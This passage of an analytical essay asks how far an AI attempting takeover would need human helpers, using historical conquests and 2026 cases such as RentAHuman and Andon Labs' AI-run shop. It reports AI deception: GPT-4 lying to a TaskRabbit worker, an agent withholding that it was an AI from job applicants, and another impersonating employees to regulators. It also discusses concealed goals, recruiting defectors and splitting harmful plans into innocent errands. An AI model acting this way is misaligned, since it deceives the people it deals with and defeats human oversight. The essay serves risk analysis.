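That September he told Luisa Rodriguez, a host of the 80,000 Hours podcast, that superintelligent AIs would at first work through the human economy. They might convert car factories to make robots and coach unskilled workers through each step by phone. Robots would do most of the work later. In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, Binder (2026) used data on American industry to estimate that a fully automated economy could double its output roughly every year. The estimate covers only growth after automation, so it doesn't show how long people will be needed before then.

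Cotra wants researchers to count how many people AI systems need, and to track how that number falls. She guesses that tens of millions of people now keep the world's AIs running. An AI would need the cooperation of one in every 250 people of working age if the number were 20 million, but only one in ten million if it were 500. She observes that at such low numbers, a few people acting under threat or a few willing defectors could make a takeover possible.

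Relying on human helpers would be harder than the fractions suggest, because helpers are not interchangeable. Lee gave the example of a mine in Chile, where someone has to be on site to do the work, so five hundred volunteers in Ohio would be no use.

### The dependence argument

The reasoning behind the hope that people could stop an AI by refusing to help it can be set out in four premises:

1. An AI has no body, money, legal standing or local trust of its own.
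2. It could not take and keep control of a society without these things.
3. People can supply them.
4. People can refuse.

The conclusion that people can stop an AI from taking control by refusing to help it does not follow from the premises as stated. For it to follow, the third premise has to be that *only* people can supply these things, and the fourth has to be that enough of them would refuse at the same time.

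The history gives reasons to doubt the stronger fourth premise. Any banker in Benares could have refused to lend to the Company, but a rival would gladly have made the loan. Likewise, chip engineers and power workers could stop an AI far more easily by acting together than any of them could alone.

They would also have to know there was something to refuse. The tens of millions of people in Cotra's estimate work for wages at ordinary companies, and most have no reason to think about what an AI might do with the electricity. A plot could depend on their labour without their agreeing to it. Siraj-ud-Daulah, by contrast, suspected Mir Jafar before Plassey, though he did too little about it.

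AI systems could be harder to suspect. Karnofsky pointed out in 80,000 Hours that many businesses use AI under terms that require every exchange to be deleted. If an AI did serious damage with an employee's password, investigators might conclude that the employee had done it. In a July interview (Rodriguez and Cox 2026), Kokotajlo added that a capable AI with the wrong goals might conceal them until it no longer had to. He thought it more likely than not that AIs would turn on people under current conditions. This is one forecaster's judgement, and critics such as Lee disagree with parts of the timetable behind it, but concealment would weaken the fourth premise even if AIs were much less likely to turn on people.

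The stronger third premise fails if an AI can *bypass* people, which means getting, without an intermediary's consent or cooperation, what that intermediary would supply. In July 2026, AI agents (models that take actions with software tools over many steps) broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face without a human accomplice. In other incidents that year, agents invented identities instead of recruiting real people. Breaking into a computer is very different from governing a country, but the agents did not have to persuade anyone to give them access.

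The premise is strongest for physical work, such as repairing a power line, which can't be done by sending messages. It is somewhat weaker for money and legal standing, since an AI may be able to use someone else's account or company. It is less clear how well the premise holds for trust. Clive was a stranger who needed the Seths to make his promises believable, but millions of people already act on what an AI tells them.

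### An outsider that starts inside

Cortés had to talk and fight his way to Tenochtitlan, whereas companies install AI systems in their own offices, give them passwords and ask them to read the files. An AI would therefore be an outsider mainly because nobody has accepted its authority. It may have far more ties to the society than the Spaniards had in Mexico.

An AI that advised every bank and ministry in a country would have the kind of ties to local elites that MacDonald thought made conquest easier. It is less clear whether those elites would help it. The ties he described depended on a history of keeping bargains, and a model that only answers emails for two ministries may not have that kind of relationship with either.

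AI systems also learn from what the society has written. The Company needed decades and a college with many Indian scholars to teach its officials Persian and Bengali, whereas a model has already learned from grammars, laws, histories and manuals before anyone uses it. In 2020 Kokotajlo described ignorance of the country as a handicap that conquerors could overcome, and he imagined an AI that had inferred only a few general facts about its makers. Current models start with much more information than that.

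An AI can also be copied. Cortés had one Malintzin, who could not interpret in Cholula and on the coast at the same time. A company can run another copy of an AI as soon as it has a free computer. Liu Zheng had to teach the Mongols about the Song navy in person, whereas an AI that had learned how a ministry worked could, in principle, pass what it knew to thousands of copies.

Copies might also reduce the principal-agent problem, because a copy is more likely than a hired stranger to share the original's goals. But Karnofsky thought that coordinating with each other could be one of the main obstacles for AIs at different companies. A model's successor is also not an exact copy, and may have quite different goals. An AI that wanted a loyal successor would face the same difficulty that developers have in giving a model the right goals.

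Other differences favour the defenders. An AI runs on computers and electricity that belong to the society it would be trying to control. Developers can retrain a model, shut it down, or test it by repeatedly putting it in the same invented situation to see what it does. Moctezuma could do none of this to the Spaniards. These advantages depend on developers noticing a problem, and on the model behaving the same way in tests as it does in use.

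These differences affect each service differently. An AI's education bears most directly on the work of interpreters and informants.

### Language

Binder wrote in August 2026 that AI systems now write so fluently that cheating at universities has become ubiquitous. A student can hand in an AI-written essay because it matches the language and style the teacher expects. Malintzin had to learn the lordly speech of Nahua nobles in childhood, and few people in Mexico could have taught it to Cortés. An AI can switch between styles as different as a lawyer's and a teenager's.

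A model that knows many languages also does not need relay interpreting. Someone who knew both Spanish and Totonac could have translated Cortés's questions in one step, and a single model can do the same for many language pairs.

Languages with little written text are a harder test, because models learn languages mainly from text. Most of the world's roughly 7,000 languages have few books or websites. A model trained only on documents could not have interpreted for the Totonacs in 1519, since it would have had almost nothing in their language to learn from. It would have needed a speaker to teach it, as the Company's officials needed the scholars at Fort William College. That speaker would have been an intermediary at least until the model had learned the language.

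The language gap would probably matter less to an AI outsider than it did to Cortés. The people who run banks, ministries and chip factories mostly work in languages with enormous written literatures. Small languages would matter if the AI needed something, such as labour at a remote mine, from a place where most people spoke nothing else. Even there, somebody would usually speak the national language.

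Even with a good translation, a listener may miss the custom behind the words, as Cortés perhaps did with Moctezuma's courtesy. An AI would probably know less about manners in most villages than in Tokyo, because very little has been written about them. Charles V's plan to hear two interpreters separately worked only if they made different mistakes. Two copies of the same model would tend to make the same mistakes, so they would be a poor check on each other.

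An AI could also replace the interpreter rather than bypass her. If two delegations negotiate through an AI translator, the AI is in the same position as the lone interpreter between five Spaniards and five Mexica. The delegations might even bring separate devices without realising that both run on the same model. The AI could soften a threat or add one, as the interpreter at the shut gate did, and each side would blame the other.

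People could guard against this more easily than Cortés could, because many of them speak two languages. A bilingual diplomat who listened to both sides would soon catch an invented demand for gold. This protection would weaken if machines translated so well that people stopped learning languages.

### Persuasion

Malintzin both interpreted and persuaded. An AI that could talk almost anybody into almost anything would hardly need intermediaries with local influence, because it could recruit the people it met.

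Karnofsky considers this danger overrated. In the 2025 interview, he argues that a million extra scientists would produce much more science, but he doubts that a million extra persuasion experts would change many minds. Political campaigns have spent a great deal of money and effort trying to get voters to switch candidates, and researchers who measure the results find it very hard to detect large effects. The advice from this work is simple, such as stressing issues on which the voter already agrees with the candidate.

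Some experiments with AI seem to show the opposite. In studies Karnofsky described, researchers had an AI explain something to people and then asked whether they were convinced. The effects were large, and the AI did as well as the best human persuaders. Karnofsky thinks many of these results came from asking people about subjects they had never thought about, did not care about and would not act on. When researchers measure behaviour, such as votes, the effects are tiny.

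The choice of outcome matters a great deal when measuring persuasion. Suppose an AI spends ten minutes arguing for a new rule on shipping containers, and support among its listeners rises from 40% to 60%. Most of them had no opinion before and may have none a week later. A rise from 40% to 41% in the share who vote for a candidate would look much less impressive, but it could decide an election. Neither figure would measure how many listeners would let a stranger into their employer's network.

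Karnofsky has a financial interest in an AI company through his wife, a co-founder of Anthropic, which is a reason to check his reassurances carefully. But his distinction between opinions and behaviour fits the history well. With both Mir Jafar and Lü Wenhuan, the offer mattered more than the wording. Clive won over Mir Jafar, who already disliked the nawab, by offering him a throne, not by arguing him into treason. The Mongols won over Lü with a good post and the sight of what had happened to Fancheng.

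Average effects are also the wrong measure for an outsider who needs only a few people. Suppose, to use invented figures, that a message would win over one stranger in 10,000. An experiment with 2,000 participants would probably find no effect, but an AI that sent the message to ten million people would gain a thousand helpers. However, if one recipient in a thousand reported the message, the police would receive 10,000 complaints. Omichund was dangerous to Clive because he knew the plan, and recruiting strangers in bulk would create thousands of people who posed the same danger.

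An AI that already knew whom to approach could avoid much of this. Karnofsky is far more worried about AI companions, the chatbots that people treat as friends or partners, than about messages to strangers. A companion may have talked with someone every day for a year and know what he fears, whom he resents and how he responds to flattery. Cortés had to rely on the Tlaxcalans for similar knowledge of their neighbours. A companion could at least start with the people most likely to agree, though how many would knowingly take an AI's side is a separate question.

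### What people know and have not written down

Published information is the easiest for an AI to get without an informant. The Company's officials needed newswriters and secretaries (munshis) to tell them how a province worked, but a model can quickly read the tax code, the land register and forty years of local newspapers itself.

Much written information is private, but an AI may still be able to get it. An AI that answers a company's emails can already read them, so it does not need a spy in the company. Human spies already get a lot of the information people try to protect. In a September 2025 interview with Rodriguez, Kokotajlo said security staff at leading AI companies had told him that Chinese agents had probably already penetrated their firms and could take what they wanted. An AI might do the same by breaking into computer systems. Unlike public files, private ones can be kept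 off the network, though this makes them less convenient to use.

Unwritten skills are a better protection. Lee thought that if everybody in the semiconductor industry vanished, leaving behind the machines and the textbooks, the rest of humanity might take decades to restart the factories. Thousands of workers in Taiwan know details such as which setting stops a particular fault on a particular machine, and an AI could not read the details they have never written down.

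Cotra gave two answers. First, companies would pay well for AIs that could do this work, so they would train them on it. Second, a sufficiently general AI might learn as a new employee does, by reading the manuals and improving through trial and error. The first is the stronger objection to the dependence argument, because the workers' own employers would be collecting the knowledge. The second would require time and access to very expensive machines, and somebody would probably notice the chips ruined by the AI's mistakes.

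An AI cannot learn people's intentions by practising on a machine, but it can often infer them from what people do in public, such as the goods they buy, the people they meet and the flights they book. For example, a ministry that rents a warehouse near a port and advertises for customs officers is probably planning to inspect more cargo.

But public facts can fit two intentions almost equally well, and then even a flawless analyst learns little from them. Cortés saw stones piled on the roofs of Cholula. To use invented figures, suppose he already thought there was a 20% chance of an ambush, and that 90% of cities planning an ambush would pile up stones, as would 80% of cities that were merely frightened of the Tlaxcalans. By Bayes' rule, the stones should have raised his estimate only to (0.2 × 0.9) ÷ (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.8), or about 22%. No amount of intelligence would get much more out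 of the stones. Other facts might have helped, such as whether the Cholulans had hidden weapons near the Spanish quarters, and an honest insider could have settled the matter.

An AI might find many such insiders without looking for them. People ask AI systems to draft their resignation letters, check their contracts and advise them on quarrels with their managers. Like some of the merchants at Chinggis Khan's court, these users may supply intelligence without realising it. Chinggis could compare what different merchants told him. An AI could do the same across a vast number of conversations, but only if its copies could share what they learned. Companies have commercial and legal reasons to keep their customers' conversations separate.

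What people tell an AI can also be wrong or self-serving. An employee who says that his manager is planning a fraud may be angry about a missed promotion, just as the Tlaxcalans who accused the Cholulans had reason to want an old enemy destroyed. An AI can search for records that support the story, but if the manager has made none and told nobody else, it has only the employee's word and must either trust him or find another person who knows.

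## Hands, money and legal identity: what AI agents still get from people

An AI that detects that a pipe is about to burst still needs a plumber to fix it. The plumber will want payment from someone who has a bank account and can be sued if the money doesn't arrive. For now that someone is a person or a company, even if an AI agent chose the plumber and agreed the price.

The law treats an AI as software or property (Krook, 2026, *The AI Criminal Mastermind*), so an agent cannot own money, sign a lease or employ anyone in its own right. If it emails a landlord and agrees a rent, the tenant is whoever it was acting for, and that can be hard to work out. When an agent offers someone a job, the worker may be dealing legally with the agent's developer, with the account holder or with the site that passed on the offer, according to *A Website Puts Human Labor Up for Rent*, a JURIST commentary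 by an Iranian lawyer.

Unlike an AI, a company is a legal person, so an AI might get round its lack of legal identity by acting through one. In 1986 the legal theorist Meir Dan-Cohen, whom JURIST discusses, imagined a firm that replaced its workers with machines, handed its decisions to computers and bought back its own shares until nobody owned it. He thought that nothing in corporate law prevented this and that people outside the firm would hardly notice the change. But his firm started with human owners. An AI outsider would normally need a person to register the company and prove their identity to a bank. After that, an agent could do most of the work in the company's name.

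### GPT-4 and the TaskRabbit worker

The best-known story of an AI hiring a person dates from March 2023, when OpenAI released GPT-4. In the usual version, GPT-4 hired a worker on the odd-job site TaskRabbit to solve a CAPTCHA, a picture puzzle that websites use to keep out bots. When the worker asked whether he was dealing with a robot, GPT-4 answered that it had trouble seeing.

GPT-4 did tell that lie, but the story leaves out how much help it had. Researchers testing whether the model could gain resources for itself supplied the TaskRabbit account and suggested hiring someone. The episode is good evidence that a 2023 model would deceive a worker to finish a task, but no evidence that it could have found a labour market, joined it and paid for work by itself.

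Accounts of surprising AI behaviour mostly circulate as cautionary tales or amusing anecdotes, according to *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026). The paper collects 26 such accounts, more than half of them directly from the scientists involved, and mostly leaves out tests staged to see whether a model would manipulate someone. To judge what a model did in a staged test, readers need to know what the researchers provided, and people who retell the story tend to omit that.

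### How an errand reaches a person

By 2026 a user could set up an agent in advance to hire people. Krook describes the simplest method, in which the user gives the agent a card number or a login for a site such as Upwork. The agent can then message workers, fill in the forms and pay.

RentAHuman, a site that opened in February 2026 with the slogan "physical labor for AI", offers a more direct route. Mehta and Deshkumar (2026), in *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans*, describe how it works. A user connects an agent through an API key (a kind of password for software) or the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way of connecting models to outside tools. The agent can then search for people by skill, place and hourly rate, or post a listing and wait for applications. The site holds the payment in escrow until the worker has done the job.

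That February, an agent on the site asked for someone to bring a cold Pepsi to "my human David" at the door of a Barcelona club at exactly 19:30. Mehta and Deshkumar describe what is almost certainly the same listing, without naming the drink, as a complete chain from software to physical action with no apparent human review. The full text, which Krook prints, makes the errand look much less independent, because David was the agent's own user and presumably knew about the delivery.

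### Many workers, few jobs

Mehta and Deshkumar downloaded all 303 public listings on RentAHuman on 20 February, about two weeks after the site opened. Posters had submitted 99 of them programmatically (52 with API keys and 47 through MCP) and the other 204 through the ordinary website. The median price was $25 per worker, and more than a third of the listings paid less than $10.

A person can also use an API key, so the 99 listings did not necessarily come from AIs. Mehta and Deshkumar looked for further signs of automation and found one account that posted 20 listings, typically 28 seconds apart. Some other listings told workers to send their results to an address that exists only on the poster's own computer, which makes sense only if a program wrote the text. These signs show that software posted the listings, but not that an AI decided to, because a person with a short script could have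 produced the same pattern. On the other hand, an agent that used the ordinary website through a browser would have counted among the 204.

Few of the jobs had visibly led to anything. On the day of the download, 168 of the 303 listings were open, 50 were cancelled, 39 were assigned to a worker, 37 were completed and nine were partly filled. Only two of the completed listings had a recorded worker.

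The site was very new, so many of the open listings may have been filled later. Posters could also close a listing by hand, and some may have received the work without formally accepting the worker. One of the researchers, for example, applied for a small job, followed an Instagram page as the listing asked and sent a screenshot, but the poster never accepted the application or paid.

*Hire a human*, an El País article (Pérez Colomé, 2026), reports a larger study by Iman YeckehZaare, a postdoctoral researcher at MIT. In that study, 87% of 779 listings were labelled as posted by a human.

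| Label on the listing | Mehta and Deshkumar, February 2026 | YeckehZaare, reported October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 300 | 676 |
| Agent or bot | 0 | 72 |
| Other | 3 | 31 |
| Total | 303 | 779 |

The site's labels are too unreliable to show that the rise from no agents to 72 reflects real growth. In February the site labelled all 99 programmatic listings as human. YeckehZaare warns that users or the platform set the labels and that nobody can check them from public data. Better evidence comes from the founder, Alexander Liteplo, who told El País that most listings come from humans who run or use agents, even though Liteplo would have a commercial reason to say the opposite.

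One job in the El País article paid $70 for standing in a Budapest square for two hours with a sign reading "An AI hired me for this job". Peter Weiler, a Hungarian artist trying out the site, wanted the sign held up. In Porto, somebody earned €9 for walking slowly in circles outside the city hall for ten minutes and filming it. The listing did not give a reason.

There is no such doubt about the supply of labour. Within two weeks, RentAHuman reported 539,000 registered workers, about 45 for each of the 12,049 places in its public listings. By July it reported more than 776,000. Signing up is free, and many of these people were probably just curious, but the typical listing in February still drew 29 applications. An AI would have little trouble finding someone willing to do a simple errand in a large city. The two studies give much less reason to think that many AIs were looking for workers.

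### Luna's shop

Andon Market, a gift shop on Union Street in San Francisco, is a fuller example of an agent managing people. Andon Labs, a start-up that tests AI agents in real businesses, rented the premises for three years. According to The Next Web's *The AI store manager fired its first human*, the company gave an agent called Luna internet access, a company card and a budget of $100,000. Andon Labs told Luna to open a shop and run it at a profit. Luna ran on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6. The shop opened in April 2026.

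Luna designed the brand, chose the stock, set the prices and opening hours, and commissioned a muralist. It advertised for staff on the job site Indeed, interviewed applicants by phone and offered some of them work after one call of five to fifteen minutes. It turned down computer science students because they had never worked in a shop. Sometimes Luna did not tell applicants it was an AI unless they asked, saying that doing so "would confuse candidates".

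Andon Labs had signed the lease. An SFGate reporter, quoted in Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026), wrote that Luna still needed people to approve its decisions. *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Andon Labs became the legal employer of the two full-time workers Luna had chosen, with guaranteed pay. If Luna had stopped supervising them, or stopped running, Andon Labs would still have owed them their wages.

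The two workers greeted customers and restocked the shelves, according to Axios' *We visited San Francisco's AI-run store so you don't have to* (2026). They also corrected for Luna's mistakes. One of them, Felix Johnson, told IEEE Spectrum that it was almost as if he ran the store himself and the AI had a checklist. The same article describes a worker named Carson, who sometimes ignored instructions to check something in the back because he did not want to leave the shop floor unattended. Carson still called Luna a "decent manager" and liked its flexibility about time off.

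Luna often made mistakes that a new human manager would be unlikely to make. It ordered 1,000 toilet covers for the staff bathroom and put the 999 it did not need on sale. It tried to hire a painter in Afghanistan. The day after the shop opened, it lost the staff rota and emailed every employee to ask whether someone could come in.

The staff could not always complete a sale either, because customers had to buy by talking to Luna on a telephone. Two visitors from a Boston hospital's psychiatry division came in June, when Luna was offline, and the employee on duty had no authority to take their money. The visitors spent about two weeks emailing Luna to buy two mugs, which arrived broken.

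### The first dismissal

In August, Luna recommended dismissing an employee who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. *Claude Was Put in Charge of Human Workers—and Fired One* (Perrigo, 2026), published in TIME, reported this as the agent's first firing, but "fired" is too strong a word. Luna had written an attendance policy months earlier and then lost track of it. It had given the employee warnings and extra training but had taken no action under the contract. Andon Labs eventually told Luna to look up its own rules and judge whether the employee was still suitable.

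Luna first suggested a formal warning and recommended dismissal only after further guidance from the company, according to MENA Startup Digest's *Andon Labs AI Agent Recommends First Employee Firing at San Francisco Store*. People at Andon Labs reviewed the recommendation and carried it out. Luna had advised that a human hold the conversation, Pirate Wires (2026) reports. By then the shop had three employees, and one of the others described Luna to Pirate Wires as "a damn near non-entity" and the job as the easiest he had ever had.

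Lukas Petersson, a co-founder of Andon Labs, said a human boss would probably have dismissed the employee much sooner. An AI outsider that managed people this loosely would struggle to run a power station. But Luna ran on a model that was already available in the spring, and Andon Labs has seen its businesses improve as models get better. A more capable agent might never lose a rota, but it still could not sign the lease.

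### Cards, wallets and identity checks

An agent can spend money much more easily than it can open an account. With a card number or a logged-in account, it can pay as any customer does, and the seller may not know that software made the payment. In September 2026, Andon Labs began offering outsiders Pion, the system it uses for its own businesses. Pion gives agents access to email, a phone line and banking, according to Slashdot. An agent with such access can act quickly, but the account belongs to someone else, who can close it.

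Opening a bank account normally requires a person. Banks in most countries must establish who a new customer is, and if the customer is a company, they must also find out which people own or control it. An AI agent can fill in the form, but the passport has to belong to a person.

Cryptocurrency is the main exception. A basic wallet is an address that receives coins and a secret key that authorises payments from it. Software can generate both without anyone's permission, so an agent can hold and send coins on its own. It still has to get coins and find sellers who will take them. Landlords and electricity companies mostly want ordinary money, and exchanges that turn coins into bank deposits generally check identities. Only 13 of the 303 listings in Mehta and Deshkumar's study were priced in cryptocurrency. The JURIST commentary reports that, some months later, the site's payment page listed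 ordinary cards and bank transfers.

An identity check shows that a real person opened an account. It is weaker evidence of who controls the account now, because people share passwords and lend accounts. The checks can also exclude legitimate workers. The JURIST author, a licensed lawyer, signed up as a worker from Iran and was told that the site's paid tasks were not available there. An agent using an American's card would not have met that obstacle.

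Agents may also use a person's name without asking. Andon Labs runs a café in Stockholm with another agent in charge, and within two weeks that agent had impersonated two employees in emails to city regulators, according to PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed*. This was a small-scale bypass, since the agent used the employees' standing with the city without their consent. It worked only as long as no official telephoned the two employees, so it would be an unreliable way to hold a three-year lease.

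### What agents have earned

An agent with its own income would depend less on the person who supplied the card. According to *Andon Labs が Pion を公開した理由* (technews, 2026), a Japanese summary of a company post, Andon Labs has spent about two years trying to find out when AI could acquire resources by itself. It began with a simulated vending-machine business. One early model treated its bank account as hacked and tried to contact the FBI. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 became the first model to beat the human baseline.

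The company then put an agent in charge of a real machine in Anthropic's office. Anthropic reports that customers talked the agent into discounts and that it gave away a tungsten cube. By the end of 2025 the best models could run such a machine at a profit. Petersson told Lichtenberg in June that he no longer thought humans could run one much better. He also said that agents did worse as a business became more complicated, and joked that there is no API for a coffee maker.

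Luna had a much harder job. Thirteen days after the opening, Andon Labs' *On Running a Real Business*, a post written in Luna's voice, reported growing revenue, consignment deals with local artists and a book club. By September the $100,000 had shrunk to $60,000, and sales were far below the cost of running the AI, according to the SFGate article that Slashdot quotes. The balance had fallen by about $8,000 a month for about five months, and at that rate the rest would be gone in less than eight more. The true rate may be slower, because some of the money presumably went on fitting out the shop. The Stockholm café took 44,000 kronor, about $4,700, in its first two weeks, but it also loses money. Part of the losses at both places comes from high rents and the wages of human staff, according to technews.

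These sums are tiny, but they are enough to pay for errands. An agent that made a hypothetical $100 a week from a vending machine could pay for four jobs at the median RentAHuman price without borrowing. Eighteenth-century armies cost too much to fund that way, so bankers could delay them by withholding loans. Like those armies, an AI that wanted its own data centre would need a great deal of money, and a lender or investor would want to know whose money it was. An agent that already worked inside a company's payment system might try to divert funds instead, but it would be relying on the company's accountants not to notice.

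### Robots that still need looking after

A robot could replace the human worker if it needed no workers of its own. Zhu and Cai (2026), in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, reviewed research published up to the end of August on AI systems that act in the world, including robots and automated laboratories. They concluded that this research had established "bounded feasibility rather than unattended open-world reliability". In other words, a robot can do a chosen task with known equipment, but researchers have not shown that it can be left alone in an ordinary building for months. The review mentions faulty sensing, inaccurate movement, wear and irreversible mistakes.

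Small error rates matter much more when nobody is there to help. A robot that gets each step right 99% of the time will finish a 100-step job without a mistake only 37% of the time (0.99 to the power of 100). A jammed gripper is a nuisance if a technician can free it in two minutes, but with no technician the first jam may end the job. To finish nine out of ten such jobs without help, the robot would have to get 99.9% of its steps right.

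Better control software will reduce such errors, and connecting a model to a machine is becoming easier. In August Anthropic previewed a standard that would let agents find and operate many kinds of programmable device. But a standard connection does not stop an agent from misidentifying what it sees. Luna repeatedly mistook an electrical cover built into the shop floor for a loose coaster and asked Carson to remove it. Carson knew better, but a robot under Luna's control might have tried to prise it up.

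In late 2026, robots can do some manual work in places that people have prepared for them, but people still repair and restock the machines and deal with whatever the designers did not expect. An AI outsider might not be in a hurry to change this while it can hire somebody in Porto to walk in circles for €9, which is cheaper than building a machine to do it.

### One errand or the whole plan

A RentAHuman worker has much less bargaining power than the merchant Omichund, who could demand a share of the nawab's treasure because he knew the whole plot. The worker who carried the Pepsi knew only a place, a time and a first name, and could not have demanded much more than the listed price because any other applicant could have done the job.

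A worker who knows only about his own errand also has less reason to refuse it, because he may not suspect any harm. Krook compares an agent that organised a crime to the mastermind in a heist film, who tells each member of the team only what that person needs to know. A worker's legal liability would probably depend on what he knew, so one who didn't know the purpose might well be innocent. JURIST similarly describes a harmful aim divided into ordinary-looking errands for different people, none of whom could see the overall purpose.

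Keeping workers ignorant causes problems for the planner too. A man hired to photograph a building will probably go home if the street is closed, because he does not know what the photograph is for and so cannot think of a substitute. The planner must foresee every such obstacle or hire someone again each time. It must also decide whether to trust the photograph. It could pay a second stranger to check on the first, as Charles V wanted his court to do with interpreters, but the second might be just as careless.

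Some work cannot be divided this way. Replacing a large transformer takes a trained crew, heavy equipment and permission to enter the site, and the crew's employer will want to know who ordered the job. Liteplo told Pérez Colomé that RentAHuman's jobs are basic because the company is concentrating on tasks anyone can do. An AI depends least on any particular person for such tasks.

Andon Labs was the intermediary with real bargaining power at Andon Market. It knew what Luna was trying to do and could overrule any of Luna's decisions. Luna could have replaced Felix Johnson by posting another advertisement on Indeed, but if Andon Labs had pulled out, Luna would have lost the premises, the card and the staff on the same day.

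## Human supporters: who might side with an AI, and whom AI could replace

Suppose Andon Labs had decided to close Luna's shop, and one of its engineers had secretly moved the agent to a server outside the company's control and kept paying the bills. The engineer would have done for Luna roughly what Lü Wenhuan did for the Mongols when he surrendered Xiangyang to them.

A defector to an AI would be someone with access or authority who knowingly helps it against the wishes of his own institution or society. Most people who help an AI don't fit this definition. A gig worker who films a city hall for a fee is selling half an hour of his time. An accountant who pays a false invoice because she thinks her manager sent it is a victim of fraud, and an electrician who keeps a data centre running is doing his job.

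These people would react differently to the truth. The accountant would try to stop the payment, and the electrician would probably ask somebody what to do. The defector would carry on, because he already knew. A company can protect its accountant by telling her to call the manager before she pays, but that advice wouldn't stop a defector.

Most of the evidence from 2025 and 2026 on who might support an AI is about what people think rather than what they do. People who say they sympathise with AI may never risk a job for it.

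### Money

The closest evidence on money comes from experiments in which people, not AIs, gave the orders. In *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) had some participants write instructions and paid others to follow them. The task was to report ten die rolls at one cent a point. An honest report was worth 35 cents, and a report of ten sixes was worth 60. In another version, the participants declared income, and 35% of the declared amount went to the Red Cross.

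People instructed to cheat as much as possible complied only about 25% to 40% of the time, although refusing cost them money. This is better evidence than a survey because it shows what people did. But the sums were tiny and nobody risked prison, so compliance might be higher with a large bribe or lower with the threat of prison.

An AI could also promise power or safety after a takeover, but a careful defector would want the reward in advance. Clive promised Omichund money for his part in the plot against the Nawab of Bengal, then refused to pay him once it had succeeded.

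### Attachment and grievance

In August 2025 OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 as the default model in ChatGPT. Many users who had come to like GPT-4o protested under the hashtag #keep4o, and within days OpenAI let paying customers use it again. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026) examines 1,482 posts from nine days of that campaign. The protest revived in early 2026, when OpenAI announced that it would withdraw the model from software developers as well. According to *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026), users called GPT-4o a companion or a substitute for a therapist, and its successors "cold" and "soulless". One researcher cited in that paper warned that a model tuned to people's emotions can lead them to oppose its retirement.

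Users were concerned about the company as well as attached to the model. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026) sorts about 57,000 posts by theme. About 8,800 concerned OpenAI's response and whether users could trust the company, slightly more than the roughly 8,550 that described experiences with the model. Liu Zheng also had a grievance against his superiors, which mattered more to his defection than any fondness for the Mongols.

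The campaigners acted on their feelings and got a large company to reverse its decision. But they campaigned openly and lawfully, sacrificed little, and as customers had no access to the model beyond their own accounts. An employee who felt the same way could do much more, though these studies provide little evidence about employees.

Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer, had access to the company's chatbot. In 2022, according to the Sentience Institute's account of public opinion, he suggested that AIs might already be sentient. He published conversations with the chatbot, and Google dismissed him. His public arguments on the chatbot's behalf gave it no money, computers or authority.

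### People who want AI to succeed humanity

Some people believe AI ought to replace humans. Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026) describes an invitation-only symposium on creating a "Worthy Successor", an AI so impressive that people would want it to take their place. Brad Carson, a former member of Congress, told the audience he wanted AI to be a tool. The organiser, Daniel Faggella, replied that Carson was probably in the only room in the country where most people disagreed with him.

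Richard Sutton, who in 2025 received the Turing Award, computer science's highest prize, has compared AIs to children. In an interview quoted in Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'*, he asked whether parents would want a button to turn off a child who did the wrong thing. Asked whether he would be at peace with AIs wiping out humanity, he said he saw nothing sacred in human DNA. The computer scientist Jaron Lanier, quoted in Futurism's *Apocalypse Now, Hopefully*, thinks that few people hold such beliefs but that those who do are in very influential positions.

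This is evidence of belief, which does not necessarily lead to defection. Someone who hopes for a worthy successor may think today's models are unworthy, and so have no reason to help one escape from its developer. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) notes that some successionists explicitly oppose human torment and destruction. But the head of an AI company who held these views could act on them without betraying the company, because he would be giving its orders.

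### What surveys can and cannot show

Sympathy for AI extends well beyond the successionists. In September 2025, Verasight's *Americans who use AI for mental health divide over legal rights* reported on 353 people who had used AI for emotional support. Of these, 38% thought some very advanced AIs should have limited rights, another 8% favoured rights like those of humans, and 34% thought they should have none. In national survey data cited in *The Sentience Readiness Index* (2026), one in five adults believed that some AI systems were sentient.

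A person can want rights for AI and still want humans to control it. Alexander and Simon (2026), in *AI Rights with an Off-Switch*, argue that American law could allow the authorities to suspend even an AI with the rights of a person, provided they saved it and could start it again. Hoel and Aguirre (2026), in *The Rights Monster*, think that granting personhood to AI would be unjustified and disastrous. Legislators who granted it would openly give AIs the legal identity that agents now have to borrow from companies, which is more than any defector could offer.

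Poll results on handing power to an AI depend heavily on how the question is worded. The Christian Post reports a survey of voters under 40 in which 41% would let an advanced AI control public policymaking. In the same survey, 35% would give it control of the world's largest militaries, but the question said the purpose was to reduce deaths in war, so respondents could assume the AI would pursue that goal.

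YouGov (2026) asked American adults how much they trusted AI to make ethical decisions. 23% trusted it a great deal or a fair amount, while 64% answered "not much" or "not at all". *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) found that opinion leaned negative even among younger adults. In Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge*, 46% were confident that AI would act in the public interest, but majorities of both parties wanted strict regulation.

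All of these are attitudes. An AI outsider could not learn from even a perfect poll which of the 41% worked at a power station, or what they would do if the AI asked them for something.

### Following an AI without taking its side

People may do what an AI tells them simply because they think it knows better. In a 2024 study, *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, students flew simulated drone missions and had to tell enemies from civilians in pictures shown for 0.65 seconds each. A robot then agreed or disagreed with them at random. When it disagreed, the students changed their minds in most cases.

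The participants had barely seen the pictures, so they had some reason to accept a second opinion, and no real lives were at stake. They were also given advice, which is easier to accept than an order to betray an employer. *When Humans Obey AI* offers a scale for measuring how far people regard AI as a legitimate authority, but the scale relies on self-reports.

An official who approves whatever an AI recommends is not a defector, because he believes he is serving his ministry. He may still give the AI more power than a defector could, since nobody will think of stopping him.

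### How AI could make supporters unnecessary

In Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar asked how many people a human, rather than an AI, would need to seize a country if AI could do those people's work. They considered systems far more capable than those of 2025, which would be better than top human experts at planning, hacking and designing weapons, and could control robots able to replace soldiers.

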